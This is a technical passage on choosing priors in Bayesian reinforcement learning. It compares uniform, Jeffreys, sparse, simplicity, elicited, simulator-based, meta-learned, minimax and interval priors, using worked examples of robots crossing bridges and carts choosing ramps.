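
A designer who knows nothing about an action's effects may give every possible next state a Dirichlet parameter of 1. This seemingly neutral prior gives every combination of next-state probabilities the same density, but with 100 next states, almost all of these combinations spread the probability widely. The most likely next state has a probability of only about 5% on average, and the chance that any next state has a probability above one half is about 1.6 in 10²⁸. The prior therefore practically rules out a grid world in which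 each move nearly always succeeds.

The Jeffreys prior, a standard default in statistics, uses a parameter of 1/2 for each outcome. In *Overall Objective Priors* (2015), Berger, Bernardo and Sun discuss a table with 998 empty cells. The Jeffreys prior adds a total of 499 pseudo-counts to the empty cells, which then outweigh the cells with data. The uniform prior adds twice as many. A parameter of 0 also fails, because the posterior is improper (its total probability is infinite) if any cell is empty. *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background* (2015) summarises Berger, Bernardo and Sun's recommendation as a parameter of about 0.8/k for k outcomes, slightly below the more intuitive 1/k.

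The table compares these priors for 100 next states.

| Prior | Parameter per state | Total pseudo-count | Chance that a second try leads to the same state as the first | Estimate for a state after 10 out of 10 transitions led there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 100 | 2% | 10% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 50 | 3% | 18% |
| Sparse, 1/k | 0.01 | 1 | 51% | 91% |
| Sparse, 0.8/k | 0.008 | 0.8 | 56% | 93% |

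Under the Jeffreys prior, the estimates also depend on how many outcomes the designer lists, even if most of them never occur. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) calls this a paradox. If the designer lists only two next states, the last figure in the Jeffreys row rises from 18% to 95%. With a parameter of 1/k, the total pseudo-count is always 1, and the estimate changes only from 91% to 95%.

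Sparse priors fail in the opposite case, when an action can lead almost anywhere. Suppose all 100 next states are equally likely, one of them is a ditch, and the first ten transitions lead to ten other states. With a parameter of 1/k, the agent then gives the ditch a probability of 0.09%, though the true probability is 1%. The uniform prior gives 0.9%. A sparse prior helps the agent learn quickly in a nearly deterministic world, but it also makes the agent quickly assign very low probabilities to dangers it hasn't yet met.

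*Marginally Specified Priors for Nonparametric Bayesian Estimation* (2012) points out that a prior that looks vague about whole states can be very informative about one feature of them. Suppose a state consists of ten yes-or-no features, one of which is whether the cart is in the ditch. There are 1,024 states, and a uniform Dirichlet prior, which has a parameter of 1 for each state, implies a Beta(512, 512) prior for each feature. The agent is then 95% sure that an action it has never tried has between a 47% and a 53% chance of putting the cart in the ditch. If a safety rule requires an expected chance of at most 10%, the agent needs 4,096 safe transitions before it may take the action freely. With a parameter of 1/1,024 for each state, it needs only four, which may be too few.

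### Simplicity

A universal prior of the kind AIXI uses gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^−L. A designer who uses it assumes that the true environment has a short description. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but the designer can list some models and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

Suppose it takes 10 bits to describe two bridges with a shared failure rate and 20 bits to describe two bridges with separate rates. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of a shared rate. After 20 successful crossings of the first bridge, a robot with uniform priors over the rates themselves estimates the second bridge's failure rate at about 4.6%, although it has never crossed that bridge. If the second bridge always fails, the robot needs to see four failures before it considers separate rates more likely.

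An agent with a simplicity prior therefore generalises well when the world is regular, but it is slow to learn an exception such as a single rotten bridge. The result also depends on the language used to measure description length. For a universal prior, a badly chosen language can even produce the dogmatic prior that keeps an agent on one policy forever.

### Experts and simulators

Experts may find it hard to state pseudo-counts but easier to give bounds. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) develops a method for constructing a Dirichlet prior from an expert's virtually certain bounds on the individual probabilities.

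Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a bridge's failure rate is below 0.2. Beta(1, 21) and Beta(2, 30) both fit this statement, but their means are 0.045 and 0.063, and the probability that the failure rate is at most 0.1 is 89% under the first and 83% under the second. If the robot needs 95% confidence in that limit to cross, it cannot cross under either prior, so the designer should ask the engineer directly about the limit of 0.1. An expert may also find it easier to say which variables affect which others, and C-PSRL uses this kind of knowledge in its causal graph priors.

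A designer can generate as many transitions as needed with a simulator, but simulated transitions are weaker evidence about the real system than real ones. Suppose a simulated bridge fails in 200 of 10,000 crossings, while the real one has a failure rate of 0.15. If the designer enters the simulated counts directly, the prior is Beta(200, 9,800). After 100 real crossings with 15 failures, the robot still estimates the failure rate at 0.021.

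The total pseudo-count should reflect how far reality tends to differ from the simulator. If the simulator predicts a failure rate m and the rates of real bridges have a standard deviation of s around such predictions, the formula for the variance of a Beta distribution gives

α₀ = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

With m = 0.02 and s = 0.04, the 10,000 simulated crossings contribute only about 11 pseudo-counts, and the estimate after the same 100 real crossings is 0.137. But the designer needs data from real bridges to estimate s.

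### Earlier data from the same environment

If there are recorded transitions from the environment where the agent will work, Bayes' rule can turn them into a prior. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called SOReL, which

1. fits a group of neural networks to the recorded transitions, as an approximate posterior over the dynamics and rewards,
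2. uses this posterior as the prior for deployment, and trains a policy in simulated environments drawn from it, and
3. predicts the policy's reward from the median result of such simulations.

The designer can then decide whether to deploy the policy before it takes a single real action.

To connect the quality of the prior with regret, Fellows and colleagues define the posterior information loss. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampled models from the true dynamics and rewards, taken over the states and actions that a policy visits. Write I for the largest such loss over all policies, γ for the discount factor and R_max for the largest possible regret. They prove that

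regret ≤ 2 R_max √( 1 − exp(−I / (1 − γ)) )

This bound holds in the true environment, without averaging over a prior, but it is small only if the model is very accurate. With γ = 0.99, the bound is below R_max only if I is below about 0.0029. To guarantee a regret of at most a tenth of R_max, I has to be below 0.000025.

For models with Gaussian noise, the information loss is the sum of the average prediction's squared error and the variance between the sampled models, divided by twice the noise variance. Suppose the state has one coordinate, the rewards are known and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average prediction is off by 0.01 and the sampled models differ by a standard deviation of 0.01, the error and the variance each contribute 0.005 to the loss. The total of 0.01 is already too large for the bound to be informative.

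The two terms are more useful as a warning, because an error much larger than the variance means that the models agree with each other but are wrong. SOReL therefore adjusts its settings to make the two terms roughly equal and their sum small.

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL in five simulated environments, using datasets they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour. In two environments, they compared its predictions with those of fitted Q-evaluation, an existing method that estimates a policy's reward from recorded data. SOReL's average error was 120 for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, and 70 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. The Half-Cheetah figure for SOReL includes only the dataset sizes where the method's two terms were in balance. The terms were out of balance with small Half-Cheetah datasets, which correctly indicated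 that those predictions were unreliable.

SOReL's weak point is that the data may not cover the states that a policy will visit. The theorem concerns those states, but SOReL estimates the prediction error on the states in the data. If the recorded robot never went near the bridge, a low error on the road is little evidence of a low error on the bridge. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that limited coverage biases the predictions, and they rely on disagreement between the networks to reveal this. SOReL also predicts only reward. A designer with a cost constraint could simulate costs in the same way, but the experiments did not test this.

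### Many related tasks

A robot that works with one bridge after another can learn what such bridges are generally like. Simchowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning. In their bandit setting, every task comes from the same unknown distribution. The agent explores during the first T tasks to estimate that distribution, then uses the estimate as its prior.

To learn how much the bridges differ, the agent has to try an action at least twice within a task. If it crosses each bridge once, it can estimate only the average failure rate, which is 5% under both Beta(1, 19) and Beta(10, 190). If it crosses each bridge twice, both crossings fail on about 4.8 of 1,000 bridges under the first distribution and about 2.7 under the second. Even 1,000 bridges are barely enough to tell the two distributions apart.

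Simchowitz and colleagues prove how many tasks are enough to bring the estimated prior within a total variation distance ε of the true one, with probability 1 − δ. For A actions with independent Beta priors and rewards of 0 or 1, the number is

T = C A² log(A/δ) / ε²

For Gaussian rewards and a Gaussian prior that allows correlations between actions, it is

T = C (A⁴ + A³ log(1/δ)) / ε²

The constant C depends on the true prior. The second number grows faster because the agent has to estimate a correlation for every pair of actions.

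The sensitivity theorem for Thompson sampling then gives a bound on lost reward in terms of ε. With ten steps per task and average rewards between 0 and 1, ε must be at most 0.005 to guarantee a loss of at most 1 per task. For six actions and 95% confidence, the first formula gives about 6.9 million tasks even with C set to one, and the second gives 78 million for the same ε. Because the bound grows with the square of the horizon, the same guarantee requires 16 times as many tasks if each task is twice as long.

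The experiments needed far fewer exploration tasks. In the ten-step problem with six correlated actions, an agent that learned both the averages and the correlations from 5,000 exploration tasks came close to one with the correct prior. Both this agent and one that learned only the averages soon overtook an agent with a fixed, wrong prior in which every action had an average of zero and no actions were correlated. The same pattern appeared in a second problem, where the agent saw a description of each action before choosing.

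In the problem with 16 possible tasks, four tasks made up 90% of the true distribution, while the wrong prior treated all 16 as equally likely. Four actions helped to identify the task. Among agents that looked one step ahead, the one with the correct prior almost always began with the action that best separated the four common tasks, while the one with the wrong prior divided its first choices evenly among the four actions. A third agent learned the prior from experience and soon behaved like the agent with the correct prior.

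These curves somewhat overstate how well the learned priors perform, because Simchowitz and colleagues tried many lengths for the exploration phase and plotted the best result at each point. They also warn that estimating a prior may be much harder when actions change the state, and they don't say how many samples MDPs would require.

A prior learned from data can also miss rare dangers. If 1% of bridges are rotten, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none, and a prior learned from those bridges may give rotten ones almost no weight. The robot also has to cross unfamiliar bridges to collect the data.

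### Priors for neural networks

Default priors can be a poor fit for neural networks too. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the value of each action without a model of the transitions. A Bayesian version places a prior, usually Gaussian, over the network's weights. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained such networks in 18 environments for *Priors Matter* and found that extreme weights were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better.

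They then tested Bayesian agents on a separate set of small video games. The agent with a Laplace prior did better than the one with a Gaussian prior, even though they had tuned the other settings for the Gaussian. A prior fitted to the weights of networks from other environments did better still.

These are priors over the parameters of a value function, so the result does not show which priors suit transition dynamics. But neural models of the dynamics raise a similar difficulty. An engineer may know how often a bridge fails and still struggle to express this as a distribution over thousands of network weights.

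### The worst-case prior

A designer with no reliable source for a prior can prepare the agent for the worst-case prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this as a game between the agent, which chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent called nature, which chooses the distribution β over MDPs. Neither sees the other's choice. Nature tries to maximize the agent's Bayesian regret rather than minimize its reward, because it could minimize reward trivially by choosing environments that offer none.

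For the warehouse cart's single delivery, taking the ramp when it is oily has a regret of 1.1, and taking the corridor when the ramp is dry has a regret of 0.7. If a share w of ramps is dry, the Bayesian regret is 1.1(1 − w) for taking the ramp and 0.7w for taking the corridor. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at w = 0.61, where both are 0.43.

If the cart takes the ramp with probability 0.39, its expected regret is 0.43 whether the ramp is dry or oily. No other policy has a lower worst-case regret. An agent with an even prior would take the corridor and have a regret of 0.7 if the ramp were dry.

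Knowing the worst-case prior is not enough to find this policy. At w = 0.61, both the ramp and the corridor are Bayes-optimal, but always taking the same one gives a worst-case regret of 1.1 or 0.7, depending on which. The cart has to mix them in the right proportion.

The game has a value if it doesn't matter who chooses first:

max over β of min over π of L(π, β) = min over π of max over β of L(π, β)

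Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed horizon, when the agent may randomise. In this setting there are finitely many deterministic policies, and Bayesian regret is a weighted average of the regret of each policy in each MDP, so the classic minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

The equality fails for regret relative to the Bayes-optimal policy if two of the MDPs share no optimal policy. An agent that sees β before choosing can reduce this regret to zero, but the cart can't guarantee regret below 0.43 if it has to choose first. It is an open question whether the game for Bayesian regret has a value with Dirichlet priors.

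The worst prior generally differs from the uniform one. For two actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the worst prior was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each action, which puts somewhat more weight on very high and very low success rates than the uniform Beta(1, 1). With parameters near zero, each action would almost always succeed or almost always fail, so one try would reveal which. With very large parameters, the two actions would have nearly the same success rate, so a wrong choice would lose little. The worst prior lies in between, and its parameters increase with the number of actions and the discount factor.

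Two algorithms search for minimax policies in larger problems. One tries a prior, finds the Bayes-optimal policy for it and uses that policy's regret to discard a large part of the remaining priors. The other alternates between small changes to the policy that lower the regret and small changes to the prior that raise it.

They tested the approach on five random sets of 16 MDPs, with five steps per run. The minimax policy had much lower worst-case Bayesian regret than the policy that is Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior. This mostly confirms that the algorithm works, since the minimax policy by definition has the lowest worst-case Bayesian regret.

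In a harder test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used Dirichlet priors over MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. They compared an approximate minimax policy with policies optimised for the uniform prior and for the worst prior they had found. They evaluated all three under six distributions, including one of deterministic MDPs and one that contained only the five-state chain. The minimax policy was the most robust overall, although the method has no guarantee in this setting.

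A policy with low worst-case regret can still be unsafe. If the threshold on the expected cost of a fall is 0.25, the cart's minimax policy exceeds it when the ramp is oily, because its expected cost is then 0.39 × 0.7 = 0.27. Taking the corridor has no cost, but its regret is too high when the ramp is dry.

Planning for the worst prior can also ignore useful knowledge. In *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) suggest planning for the worst prior among those that agree with an observed statistic. For example, if records showed that at most 40% of ramps were dry, the cart should always take the corridor, which would keep its Bayesian regret to at most 0.28. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis found no useful way to calculate such policies for large problems.

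### Sets of priors and prior-data conflict

A designer can check any prior against the first data. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior that led the robot to cross an unsafe bridge about 45 times, the probability of three or more failures in the first ten crossings is 0.06%. With the true failure rate of 0.3, it is 62%. Three failures raise the posterior mean only to 0.036, far below the limit of 0.1, but they are strong evidence that the prior is wrong. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch a prior-data conflict. A robot that stopped and asked for help at this point would often avoid most of the 45 crossings.

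The interval method of Suilen and colleagues responds to such conflicts automatically. For each transition, the designer gives a range of prior probabilities from l to u and a range of strengths from n₁ to n₂, measured in pseudo-counts. After N tries of an action, k of which led to the next state in question, the new bounds are

l′ = (n l + k) / (n + N) and u′ = (n u + k) / (n + N)

For the lower bounds, the method uses the high strength n₂ if every observed frequency for that state and action is at or above its lower bound. If any frequency is below its lower bound, the method uses n₁, which gives the data more influence. The rule for the upper bounds is the same with the directions reversed.

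Suppose the prior range for the bridge's failure rate is 0.05 to 0.15, with strengths of 5 and 50. Two failures in 20 crossings agree with the prior, and the range narrows to 0.064 to 0.136. Six failures instead conflict with the prior, and the range moves to 0.25 to 0.27. With a fixed strength of 50, it would have moved only to 0.12 to 0.19.

After 20 crossings, the new range is only 0.02 wide and does not contain the observed frequency of 0.3, although a conflict can make a range wider in other cases. The ranges converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but they are not confidence intervals, because the method does not guarantee with any stated probability that they are correct before then. Suilen and colleagues also describe a version that uses confidence intervals and has this guarantee.

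At any time, the agent can calculate a policy for the worst probabilities within the current ranges. In a betting game where the player won only 20% of bets, this policy was optimal from the start. An agent that planned with single estimates and started with 10 pseudo-counts for each outcome needed almost 10,000 games to recover from its bad estimates. It was also more likely to overestimate its performance.

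The interval method can also adapt to changes in the environment if the designer limits the strengths. In a chain of 30 states, Suilen and colleagues swapped the effects of the actions after anywhere from 100 to 100,000 runs. Only the interval method found the best policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster when the limit was lower.

However, the method does not make learning safe, because the agent collects its data with an optimistic policy and uses the cautious one only afterwards. The designer also has to know in advance which transitions are possible.
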